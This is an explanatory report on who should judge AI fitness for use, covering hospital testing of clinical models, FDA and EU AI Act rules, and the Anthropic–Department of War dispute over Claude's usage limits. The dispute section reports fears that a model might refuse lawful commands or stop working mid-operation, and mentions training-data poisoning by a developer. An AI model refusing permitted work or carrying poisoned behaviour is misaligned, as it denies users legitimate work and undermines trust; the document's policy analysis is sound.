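| Checked all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Checked at least a few for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Checked all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Checked at least a few for bias | 73% | 74% |

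Most of the hospitals that did not report an accuracy check in 2024 said they did not know whether they had done one. The answers are self-reported, and only about half of the invited hospitals took part. A hospital that answered yes may have run a silent trial like Mass General Brigham's or a much more modest check.

Questions about specific steps produce lower figures. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* describes a 2022 survey of hospitals that used imaging AI cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. Only 26% had tried every tool on sample images from their own patients, and 23% did no monitoring once a tool was in use. That survey is older and much smaller, and practice has probably improved since.

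Hospitals with more money and expertise are more likely to test AI models. Nong and colleagues found that testing was more common at hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or had built their own models. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, citing the same research, adds that testing was less common at rural hospitals, hospitals serving deprived areas and "critical access" hospitals, which are small and remote. Patients at these hospitals are therefore less protected from a bad purchase. Until recently, this mattered less because such hospitals bought less AI. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86% of those in a larger system.

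That may be changing with generative AI, which writes text such as clinical notes and discharge summaries. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. Critical access hospitals have the least capacity to check a model. After adjusting for other differences, the paper found them about eight percentage points less likely than other hospitals to use predictive AI, but no less likely to use generative AI. Generative tools need more checking and are harder to test, because a discharge summary can be wrong in many more ways than a risk score.

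### Pooling and buying tests

A customer that cannot run a test may be able to share or pay for one. In Pew's survey, 28% of hospitals always consulted others that already used a tool. Among hospitals that monitored their tools, 16% left this to the vendor and another 45% combined the vendor's monitoring with their own. But the Epic results show that one hospital's experience can be a poor predictor of another's, and a hospital that relies entirely on the vendor's monitoring gives much of the decision back to the vendor.

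Sharing the method and keeping the data local works better. Wong and colleagues ran the same analysis separately at each of the four health systems and pooled only the results, so no patient data left any site. Each hospital got its own figures and could compare them with the others'. But all four are large organisations, and most have university researchers on hand.

Small hospitals also see too few cases to test a model well. The two critical access hospitals in Mass General Brigham's trial had more than 11,000 patient visits in five and a half months, but only 102 cases of sepsis under Sepsis-3 and 19 under the quality-reporting definition. Nineteen cases are too few to measure sensitivity precisely. These two hospitals could rely on a nine-hospital group that trained and tested the model for all its members. An independent hospital would have to join with similar ones or find outside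 help, and Nong and colleagues call for public programmes to provide technical support.

Even a well-equipped customer may be unable to test some models. In an editorial published with the 2021 study, researchers from the University of California, San Francisco and the health company Kaiser Permanente urged health systems to employ data scientists who could test models locally, but warned that more complex models might present "insurmountable barriers" to doing so. In that case, they argued, developers would have to publish more about performance, or provide code and data so that others could check whether a model would work elsewhere.

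Even a good test may not change what a customer does. Michigan's hospital did not switch its alerts from the first version of Epic's program to the second until November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers had published the poor results. In August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version. Some may have had good reasons, since retraining the new version takes staff and data, and a hospital may consider a weak alarm better than none. But local knowledge is supposed to justify letting the customer decide, and a customer that keeps a tool mainly because replacing it is a nuisance is not using that knowledge.

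## The case for an outside body, or for dividing the decision

A developer earns money by selling a system, and a customer usually expects to save time or money by using it. If both want the deal to go ahead, neither has much reason to look hard for evidence that would stop it. The people whom errors would harm take no part in the deal. An outside body such as a regulator doesn't profit from the sale and can demand documents that a small customer could only request. Its minimum standard also protects patients at hospitals that do no testing of their own.

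Another view is that each party should answer for what it can observe. Raman and colleagues discuss speech recognition software, which makes more errors with speakers of African American English. A developer can measure that difference before selling the software, so on this view it answers for the error rate. A court that uses the software to transcribe hearings is better placed to find out whether the errors enter the official record and affect cases, so it answers for how it uses the transcripts.

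When the work is divided this way, each party may assume that the other has checked. It also leaves open who has the final say. Giving both a veto would prevent some bad deployments, but not those that both parties want. Dividing the work therefore fits fairly well with having an outside body. The developer and the customer produce the evidence, and the outside body makes sure that they do and can step in if the evidence is poor.

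### How a device regulator tests a claim

Medical device regulation shows how an outside body works in practice. The maker states an intended use, gathers evidence that the product achieves it, and submits both for review. Hill reproduces the questions that an international group of regulators wants makers of medical software to answer:

- Is there a valid link between the software's output and the medical condition?
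- Does the software process its input correctly and give accurate, reliable output?
- Does using that output achieve the intended purpose, in the intended patients, during real care?

The last question depends on what the maker says the product is for, and so does the level of risk. The same group sorts software into four risk categories, with IV the highest. For a critical condition such as bleeding in the brain, software that only informs a doctor's decision is in category II, and software that makes the diagnosis is in category IV. A firm could make either claim about the same program. The more modest claim needs less evidence, even if busy doctors end up treating the output as a diagnosis.

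The maker decides much of how its model is tested. A regulator can reject the resulting evidence, but it assesses the model for the use the maker proposed, and a hospital may intend a different use.

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration clears most AI medical devices through its 510(k) pathway, in which a maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Later makers can then compare their devices with the newly cleared one. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, argue that this lets gaps in the evidence pass from one product to the next. Novel devices can take the De Novo pathway, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective, and high-risk devices need premarket approval, which involves a fuller review. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared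 Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 691 AI devices up to 2023, of which 668 used the 510(k) pathway, 20 used De Novo and three had premarket approval.

A hospital can easily overestimate what a 510(k) clearance shows. Healthcare Innovation's *AI at the Bedside* (2026) explains that clearance is not an independent finding that the device is safe and effective on its own merits, and does not guarantee that the device will work equally well in different clinical settings. Two lawyers wrote the article, one of whom spent nearly 30 years in the FDA's legal office.

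### What clearance shows about patients

Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They followed the trial registration numbers in the FDA's public summaries and searched PubMed, a database of medical research. They found registered trials for 34 devices, posted results for twelve and peer-reviewed publications for twelve. Only three devices had a trial whose main measure was an outcome that matters to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live normally. Most of the other trials measured accuracy. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

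The paper's title is a little stronger than its method allows. The search could not find studies that makers had kept private, and it did not systematically cover unregistered ones. Some of the FDA's summaries were not available in full. The paper also describes the 34 trials as prospective, meaning they follow patients forward in time, although its breakdown lists four as retrospective. Still, even if the search missed nine out of every ten trials of patient outcomes, only about 30 devices, or 2%, would have had one. The earlier count of 691 devices also suggests that such trials are rare. Only 368 of the devices' public summaries reported any details of a study, and six of those studies were randomised trials.

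Not every device needs a trial that counts deaths. If a program outlines the chambers of the heart on a scan, and a radiologist would otherwise draw them by hand, accuracy and time saved may be enough evidence. Accuracy is not enough for a program that advises doctors whom to treat, because correct advice does not help patients if it arrives too late or staff ignore it. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not sort the devices by how much they do without a doctor, so their study cannot show how many of the 1,357 should have had an outcome trial. It also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so it cannot show whether AI products are any worse than the rest.

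In an analysis of 950 cleared AI devices, 6% were linked to recalls, and nearly half of those recalls came within a year of clearance. Review before sale evidently misses some faults that appear soon afterwards, which is an argument for both continued monitoring and stricter review.

A lack of public evidence is a problem for buyers even if the regulator has seen more. Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, one of the study's authors, told the radiology news site AuntMinnie that clearance is "the beginning of due diligence, not the end". In the site's article *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, he advises buyers to ask for the trial's registration number and main measure, and to ask whether its patients resembled their own and whom it excluded. Five of the 12 cardiovascular trials excluded pregnant women, which a hospital that treats pregnant women for heart problems would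 want to know before buying.

### What the FDA leaves to hospitals

Some medical software never reaches the FDA because in 2016 Congress took certain decision-support programs out of the legal definition of a medical device. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists the conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information, advise a health professional, and let that professional review the basis for its advice instead of relying mainly on the software. A program that looks for bleeding in scans is therefore still a device, but one that reads a patient's record and suggests a drug to a doctor, with reasons, may not be.

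The FDA revised its interpretation of these conditions in January 2026, in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One change concerns programs that give a doctor a single recommendation instead of a list of options. According to *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such a program if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Covington thinks the revision is not fundamental, since many of the agency's policies are unchanged. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider the changes more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA made them without asking for public comment.

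If a program falls outside the device rules, the FDA does not check the maker's claims before the program goes on sale. According to lawyers writing in Healthcare Innovation, hospitals then have to evaluate the program's performance, make sure staff use it properly and manage the risk. But the surveys of hospitals showed that many do not test the models they buy.

The exemption also depends heavily on the doctor who reads the advice. If a program cites a treatment guideline, the doctor can look it up and see whether it fits the patient. But when the advice comes from a model trained on millions of records, a list of the factors that influenced the recommendation may not help the doctor tell whether it is wrong. The legal test for exemption concerns who makes the final decision, so passing it is not evidence that a program's advice is good.

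### How EU law divides the duties

The EU's AI Act covers far more than medicine. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, education, policing, migration and access to essential services. For these uses it gives the provider (the developer) and the deployer (the customer) separate duties:

| Part of the Act | What it does |
|---|---|
| Article 3 | Defines the intended purpose, which the provider sets, and reasonably foreseeable misuse outside it |
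| Article 13 | Makes the provider give the deployer instructions for use, including the system's accuracy, its known risks and how people should oversee it |
| Article 25 | Turns a customer into the provider if it changes a system's purpose and so makes the system high-risk |
| Article 26 | Makes the deployer follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system, and stop using it and report if it appears dangerous |

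The provider decides what the system is for and has to show that it is suitable. The deployer has to use it only for that purpose and monitor how it performs. This division makes each party responsible for what it can observe, but it leaves the deployer with rather few duties before the system goes live. Article 26 does not expressly require a hospital or employer to first measure accuracy on its own cases, the kind of test that exposed the weakness of Epic's sepsis program at Michigan.

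In the European Union, outside bodies have a limited role in assessing high-risk AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, notes that among the listed high-risk uses, only biometric systems such as face recognition currently involve an outside assessor. Products that already need an outside check under other EU laws, as many medical devices do, are a separate group. The provider of a recruitment tool assesses its own system, though national authorities can investigate later. The decision is therefore not quite divided, because in most cases the developer still makes it, but under rules that a regulator can enforce.

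Almost none of this division applies yet. The July amendments postponed the main high-risk duties, including those in Articles 13, 25 and 26, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes what stayed on schedule. The Act's outright bans already apply, and most of its transparency rules have applied since August 2026. Providers and deployers must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the amendments softened this duty. Laws on medical devices, employment and discrimination apply regardless of the AI Act's timetable.

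The high-risk duties will not apply to an older product, such as a recruitment tool put on sale in November 2027, unless the developer later makes a significant change to its design. The amending law extends this exemption to every later copy of the same model. A developer could therefore gain by launching early and not changing the product, though few AI products stay unchanged for long. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

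### A chatbot that becomes a recruitment screener

Suppose an employer pays for a general chatbot and asks it to score 500 job applications and pick 20 people for interview. Recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list, and leaving the final choice to a human recruiter would not necessarily exempt the chatbot. Angene (2026) explains in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool may count as high-risk if it materially influences the decision. In this case, the recruiter would never see the 480 applications that the chatbot did not pick.

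Who has to show that the chatbot is suitable depends largely on what its developer has said about it. The table combines the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) with the amended text of the Commission's *Article 25*, and applies once the postponed duties are in force.

| What the developer says | Who has the provider's duties | What the developer owes the employer |
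|---|---|---|
| The chatbot suits all kinds of work, with no consistent exclusion of high-risk uses | The developer | Everything a high-risk provider owes, including instructions for use |
| The chatbot is for a low-risk job, such as answering questions about office policy, with no ban on changing it into a high-risk system | The employer | Technical documents, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing |
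| Customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system | The employer | No duty to cooperate or hand over documents under the rule on changed purposes |

The draft guidelines are relevant to the disagreement over acceptable use policies that CEE Legal Matters described. In the Commission's view, a developer that sells a chatbot for any use cannot avoid the high-risk duties by not mentioning recruitment, or by prohibiting it in the terms of service while its advertising shows the chatbot sorting CVs. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

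Oddly, an outright ban leaves the employer with all the provider's duties but without the right to information that would help it carry them out. A developer can reasonably argue that it should not have to help a customer pursue a use it has forbidden. But it may have forbidden the use because its tests showed that the model ranks applicants badly. Passing on a list of known failures would take little effort and might persuade the employer to stop. Another paragraph of Article 25 requires anyone who supplies a model for use in a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and access it will provide. It isn't obvious how this applies when the supplier has banned the use. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on the article.

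Many employers will buy a finished screener instead. The software firm that built it is then the provider, even if it relies on another company's model. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) studied this arrangement with developers and compliance staff at a bank. Their example system uses a general model that the firm did not train to extract information from CVs, score each applicant against the job description and produce a shortlist. They turned the Act's technical requirements into a checklist for the firm. They concluded that the firm may be unable to get the information it needs from the model's developer, which would make it harder for the employer to oversee the system. They have not yet measured how well the checklist works in practice.

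To show that the screener works, the employer could interview a random sample of the rejected applicants. If it interviewed 48 of the 480 and found six strong candidates, it could estimate that the chatbot had rejected about 60. This is a better test than comparing the chatbot's shortlist with the choices of the employer's own recruiters, because a chatbot that copied their mistakes would score well. It is also better than tracking how well the new staff perform, which leaves out the people the chatbot turned away. Only the employer can run the interview test, but the developer can run a different one before the sale, by changing the name on otherwise identical CVs and checking whether the scores change. A regulator could require both tests without judging any applicants itself.

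### Delay, scope and expertise

The obvious objection to outside review is that it takes too long. Patients may go without a useful product during the review, and Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have replaced a version of their software by the time a trial of it ends. Delay can also leave people unprotected. EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for the listed uses and by a year for regulated products because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Employers can keep using screeners in the meantime.

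One reply is to ask for evidence in stages. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose tests on existing, varied patient data before clearance, studies of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and, afterwards, trials of at least 2,000 patients to measure outcomes. This would let a product reach hospitals before the outcome trials were finished. The FDA can also approve a plan for certain future changes in advance, so the maker does not need a new review for each one.

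The proposed numbers are less convincing than the idea. Suppose a trial has 2,000 patients, half of them treated with the tool's help, and the tool cuts the death rate from 5% to 4%. That would be a large benefit, but the expected difference would be only ten deaths, with 50 without the tool and 40 with it. Even if the tool did nothing, chance alone would produce a gap of ten or more deaths, in either direction, in over a quarter of such trials. Regulators would have to base the size of each trial on how common the outcome is, and trials for rare outcomes would be much larger and slower.

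A second complaint is that outside review covers too little. The FDA does not examine exempt software, and the EU requires outside assessors for few of its listed uses. Both systems start from the developer's stated purpose, which works especially badly for language models. The legal scholars Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt have proposed that providers of medical language models assess every reasonably foreseeable use.

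Smith and Price (2025), in *Do Specialized Medical LLMs Demand a Radically New Approach*, doubt that this would work. They find it hard to separate the foreseeable uses of such a flexible model from whatever people actually do with it, and they think that trying to cover every use beforehand could make regulation "unworkable". They also worry that it would give providers more power over how their own products are regulated. They point out that doctors already use drugs and devices outside their intended uses, and that health systems will often have to manage how these models work in practice. Leaving this to health systems is sensible for a large teaching hospital, but for a small rural one it brings back the problem that an outside body was meant to solve.

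Widening the scope also has drawbacks. The think tank CERRE, in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), warns that a firm with no high-risk products may have to support a customer that has turned one of its products into a high-risk system. CERRE wants clear limits on how much help these firms must give. Without such limits, a developer might ban every high-risk use, and under the amended Article 25 its customers would then get less information.

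Regulators may also lack the knowledge to judge AI systems. The EU's amending law calls on the Commission to give its AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but leaves the funding to the normal budget process. The law also divides AI into types, such as systems that process text, systems that process images and generative systems, and requires outside assessors to be competent in the types they are approved to assess. As a stopgap, it lets some bodies that already assess other regulated products assess AI for 18 months, under certain conditions. Some of these bodies may know much more about the products than about AI.

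A regulator can be useful without knowing every hospital ward. It can make developers disclose the failures they have found, make hospitals report their local results, and investigate when the two conflict. This takes far less expertise than deciding in advance whether a model is fit for each use, but it works only if the regulator has the power to suspend a use and hospitals collect results.

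## The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War

Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, disagreed about how the military could use Claude, with no regulator between them. The dispute reached two federal courts in 2026. One ruled for Anthropic and the other for the department, but neither decided whether Claude was fit for the disputed uses.

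### From contract terms to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in November 2024 through the software company Palantir. From March 2025 the Department had its own version, Claude Gov. Its terms were looser than the civilian ones but still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department seemed content with these terms. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* (2026), the Department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

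That autumn the two sides negotiated over putting Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the Department's platforms. The Department wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, made the demand general policy in his "any lawful use" memo. He placed it under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

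On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, the Department would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label no American company had ever received. Hegseth also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused to accept the clause on 26 February.

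Amodei called the two threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. They are easier to reconcile than he suggested, because an army that depends heavily on a product has more to fear from a supplier who might withhold it. But the Department planned to keep using Claude for up to six months after applying the label. This makes the danger look less urgent than the Department claimed, though replacing a system in daily use takes time.

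On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. (A government lawyer later told Lin that Hegseth's announcement had "absolutely no legal effect at all".) On 3 March Hegseth signed two designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, each under a different law. The Department then gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts, because Congress had reserved cases under one of the laws for the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

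- 26 March: Lin, a federal district judge in San Francisco, provisionally blocked the designation before her and the orders of 27 February.
- 8 April: The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case.
- 27 August: Lin gave her final ruling for Anthropic and set aside the designation before her.
- 25 September: The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one.
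- 13 October: Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case.

The full court had not answered by 20 November. Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The government's appeal against Lin's March order was also still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. For now, the Department can keep Claude out of its systems under one law, although Lin has struck down its use of the other.

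### Errors and principles

Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he considered current models too unreliable to run them, though he accepted that such weapons might become critical to national defence. He offered to work with the Department on improving reliability, but the Department did not accept. In remarks that the radio station WBUR (2026) broadcast in March, he blamed a "basic unpredictability" that nobody had solved. He raised oversight as a separate problem, since an army of drones might have no human soldiers deciding whom to shoot. Even with more reliable models, someone would still have to decide who supervises the drones.

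Amodei's public objection to mass surveillance was about whether it should be allowed. The US government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei considered such surveillance incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal, and argued that the law had not caught up with the technology. A better model would strengthen this objection because the picture would be more complete.

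In court, Anthropic also made an argument about Claude's fitness for surveillance. It believed that Claude might retrieve far more information than the operator intended and so break civil-liberties laws by accident. Another concern is that even an accurate screening program can flag mostly innocent people when its targets are rare. Suppose a program searches the records of 300 million people for 1,000 who are planning attacks, finds 90% of them, and wrongly flags one in every thousand innocent people. It would flag 900 plotters and about 300,000 innocent people, so only about one alarm in 330 would be correct.

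The Department said it wanted neither use. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the Department did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement. This left less to disagree about in practice, but Parnell ruled out illegal surveillance, while Amodei was worried about bulk purchases of data, which are legal now. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the limits would change whenever the law did, and the Department's own lawyers would usually be the first to interpret them.

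### The Department's case

The Department's first argument was about command authority. Emil Michael, its chief negotiator, told the press that a company could not sell AI to the Department and then stop it from doing "Department of War things". MeriTalk reported that after the D.C. Circuit's April order, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, similarly wrote that operational control belonged to the president and the Department, "not a tech company". A supplier's terms limit the armed forces in a way that no public body has approved, and the next supplier may add a different limit.

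Anthropic replied that it had never tried to direct operations. Amodei wrote that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and Anthropic proposed contract language disclaiming any role in them. But a ban on a whole class of missions restricts what a commander can do with the tool, even if the company stays out of every other decision.

The Department also objected to depending on a supplier's consent. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. A commander can plan around a fixed ban by using another tool, but planning around a phone call is harder because nobody knows in advance how long the answer will take or what it will be.

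An Anthropic executive added to this worry by questioning a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says that press reports in the court record described concerns Anthropic had raised with Palantir about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode created doubts about whether Anthropic "would cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested that it was a misunderstanding, and Lin noted that Michael had identified no action by Anthropic to stop the use. Still, an officer responsible for a dangerous operation would have some reason to be uneasy if a supplier was asking questions about it.

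Michael turned these complaints into a security argument in the memorandum supporting the designations. He warned that a malicious developer could poison a model's training data, that Claude might get worse as Anthropic added new data, and that the Department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also cited Anthropic's statements to the press as evidence of hostility.

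The memorandum's argument for singling out Anthropic is its weakest part. Any developer, including one that accepts "any lawful use", could poison its training data. The officials who recommended the designation relied on Anthropic's need to keep updating Claude, but Lin found that they had not explained why this made Claude riskier than other regularly updated software.

The Department's best answer is that Anthropic, unlike its competitors, had refused to let it use the product for certain lawful purposes. Thayer (2026) took roughly this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, arguing that a supplier of critical AI creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful military uses. On this view, the Department only has to doubt that the next version of Claude will do what a commander lawfully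 asks; it doesn't have to suspect sabotage.

### Who controls Claude after delivery

Anthropic's head of public-sector business, Thiyagu Ramasamy, gave written evidence that the company could not access, alter or shut down Claude once it was running on the Department's classified systems. Michael did not dispute this in his reply. The government's lawyer told Lin that, as far as he knew, the Department was not aware of any way for Anthropic to change Claude without the Department's consent, and that it was carrying out an audit to find out.

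In her August ruling, Lin found that the two restrictions existed only in the contract. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), she found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically after deployment and could not directly see how the Department used the model. If a unit had broken the terms, Anthropic might never have found out. Anthropic was therefore far from having a veto in the middle of a battle, but it could also learn little about how well Claude performed in military use.

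The D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, focused more on what happens before delivery. Anthropic trains each new version of Claude, and the training shapes what Claude will and will not do. The Department could keep an old version, but Katsas wrote that it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

Both findings can be true. Suppose the Department installs one version of Claude in March, and in September Anthropic releases a more capable one that refuses more requests about targets. Anthropic cannot alter or disable the March copy. The Department can test the September version, then decide whether to install it or keep the older one. Anthropic's influence therefore takes effect slowly, through new versions, and the Department can examine each change first. This influence is a good reason to worry about depending on one developer for years, but a much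 weaker reason to fear that Anthropic will switch Claude off during an operation.

The majority also took the fear of a sudden failure seriously. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail. If Anthropic cannot reach the installed copy, the most likely cause of such a shutdown would be a tendency to refuse that the model already had when the Department installed it. Engineers could test for this tendency by running Claude through simulated operations. The Department feared that Claude would refuse when it should act, and Anthropic feared that it would act wrongly, so both were partly worried about how reliably Claude behaves in military conditions.

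### Why the courts disagreed

The courts were applying different laws, which explains part of the difference.

| | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement provision from 2011 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function |
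| Control over Claude | Anthropic could not enforce its limits technically or see how the Department used Claude | Anthropic shapes each new version through training |
| Why the Department acted | To retaliate for protected speech | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the majority held that under the 2018 law a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges therefore had to find only that Anthropic's training and restrictions could deny the Department a function it wanted.

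The appeals court disagreed with Lin about the Department's motive. Hegseth had threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and had tied it to the contract clause, which supports the appeals court's explanation. But Anthropic had already spoken publicly about these dangers, and when Hegseth announced the designation he attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" as well as its terms. The Department had also worked under the same two restrictions for months without calling Anthropic a security risk. Lin took this as a sign that it was punishing the company for going public.

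Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling. She read "manipulate" in the 2018 law as covering only deliberate subversion and deception, because it appears beside terms such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and put them in a contract. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

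Her warning is strong because every AI developer trains its models. If training counts as manipulation, any developer that insists on a limit could become a security risk. The words "any person" support the majority's reading, and the judges were reluctant to second-guess the Secretary on military supply. They accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without checking how each contractor might use Claude, which they expected to be slow and costly.

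In its petition, Anthropic repeats much of Henderson's concern. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also complains that the Department changed its reasons. After Anthropic denied being able to alter a deployed model, the Department said its "true concern" was the changes Anthropic could make before each new version. Anthropic also objects that Hegseth acted without first giving it notice and a chance to respond. The majority had called any such error harmless, because Anthropic later put its case to Hegseth and he rejected it in June.

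Nobody in either case disputed that the Department could stop buying Claude, but the designation also affects companies that sell to the Department. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in mid-July the Air Force told many of the biggest military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons and control software by 1 September or put all their Pentagon business at risk. A developer that refuses the military one use may therefore lose other firms as customers, even for uses that nobody objects to. *Dispatch from Anthropic v Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a clause in a defence bill, then before Congress, that would stop the government from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms but leave the Department free to buy from someone else.

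### What nobody decided about fitness

Neither court decided whether Claude could safely run an autonomous weapon. Lin wrote in March that the public argument over who should judge what is safe was "not for this Court to answer in this litigation". According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit left it to the Secretary to balance the risks from new technology. Under that approach, judges defer to the customer on military procurement without deciding whether the customer is right about the model.

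Neither side had much legal reason to prove its case on reliability. Anthropic had to show that the government had retaliated against it or exceeded its legal authority, and it could have won on those points even if Claude were perfectly reliable. The Department had to show a supply-chain risk, which did not require showing that Claude could choose targets correctly.

The rulings contain little evidence on whether Claude was safe for the two uses. In her March account of the facts, Lin attributed Anthropic's belief that it was unsafe to "its training and testing", citing a written declaration by a co-founder, Jared Kaplan. She gave no error rate and described no test of target selection from either side. News accounts of the later opinions mention no such test either. The filings may still contain one, since the appendix in the D.C. Circuit alone runs to 422 pages. The parties agreed that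 Lin could decide the case on the written record, as Roger Parloff reported in Lawfare, so no engineer had to defend a reliability claim at trial.

The Department's satisfaction with Claude does not replace such a test. Anthropic said it had received only positive feedback from its government customers, and the Department did not dispute this. Those customers were using Claude for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning, under terms that banned lethal autonomous warfare. Good results in that work are weak evidence that Claude could pick targets without human review.

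Some independent engineers are more pessimistic than Anthropic. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings, of George Mason University's engineering college, calls generative AI "inherently unreliable" and wants governments to ban it from controlling or guiding any weapon. The ban would last until researchers can model and predict hallucinations, which are false outputs presented as fact. It would apply even to weapons that a human supervises, whereas Amodei objected only to full autonomy and called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy.

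Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, extends the objection to software that helps people choose targets. She argues that the focus on companies' "red lines" obscures the larger problem that the technology is too inaccurate to use for targeting at all. Khlaaf says generative AI is often around 50% accurate, but accuracy varies so much between models and tasks that a general figure cannot predict how Claude would perform on a particular military job. Her point about where to draw the line is stronger, because if a model often suggests the wrong target, a hurried officer may approve the suggestion, and Anthropic's ban on full autonomy would not prevent that.

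Unlike Amodei, Cummings says what would have to change before the ban could end. Amodei offered to help make the models more reliable, but he did not say in his statement how reliable they would have to be for Anthropic to agree to their use in autonomous weapons. The Department therefore could not meet his objection by producing a test result.

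## What developers know and what their documents tell customers

Anthropic's doubts about Claude in autonomous weapons rested on its own training and testing, and the court rulings include no error rate that anyone else could check. Similarly, a hospital buying a program to sort emergency patients often knows about the program's failures mostly from what the developer chose to write down, and the developer may have good reasons to disclose little.

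### What each side can see

| | The developer knows more about | The customer knows more about |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What the model learned from, and whether test questions were in it | Its own patients, applicants or suspects |
| Errors | What went wrong in testing, and what other customers have reported | Which errors its staff would catch, and which would do the most harm |
| Changes | What the next version will do differently | New staff, equipment and procedures |
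| Alternatives | How the model compares with earlier versions | What would happen without the model |

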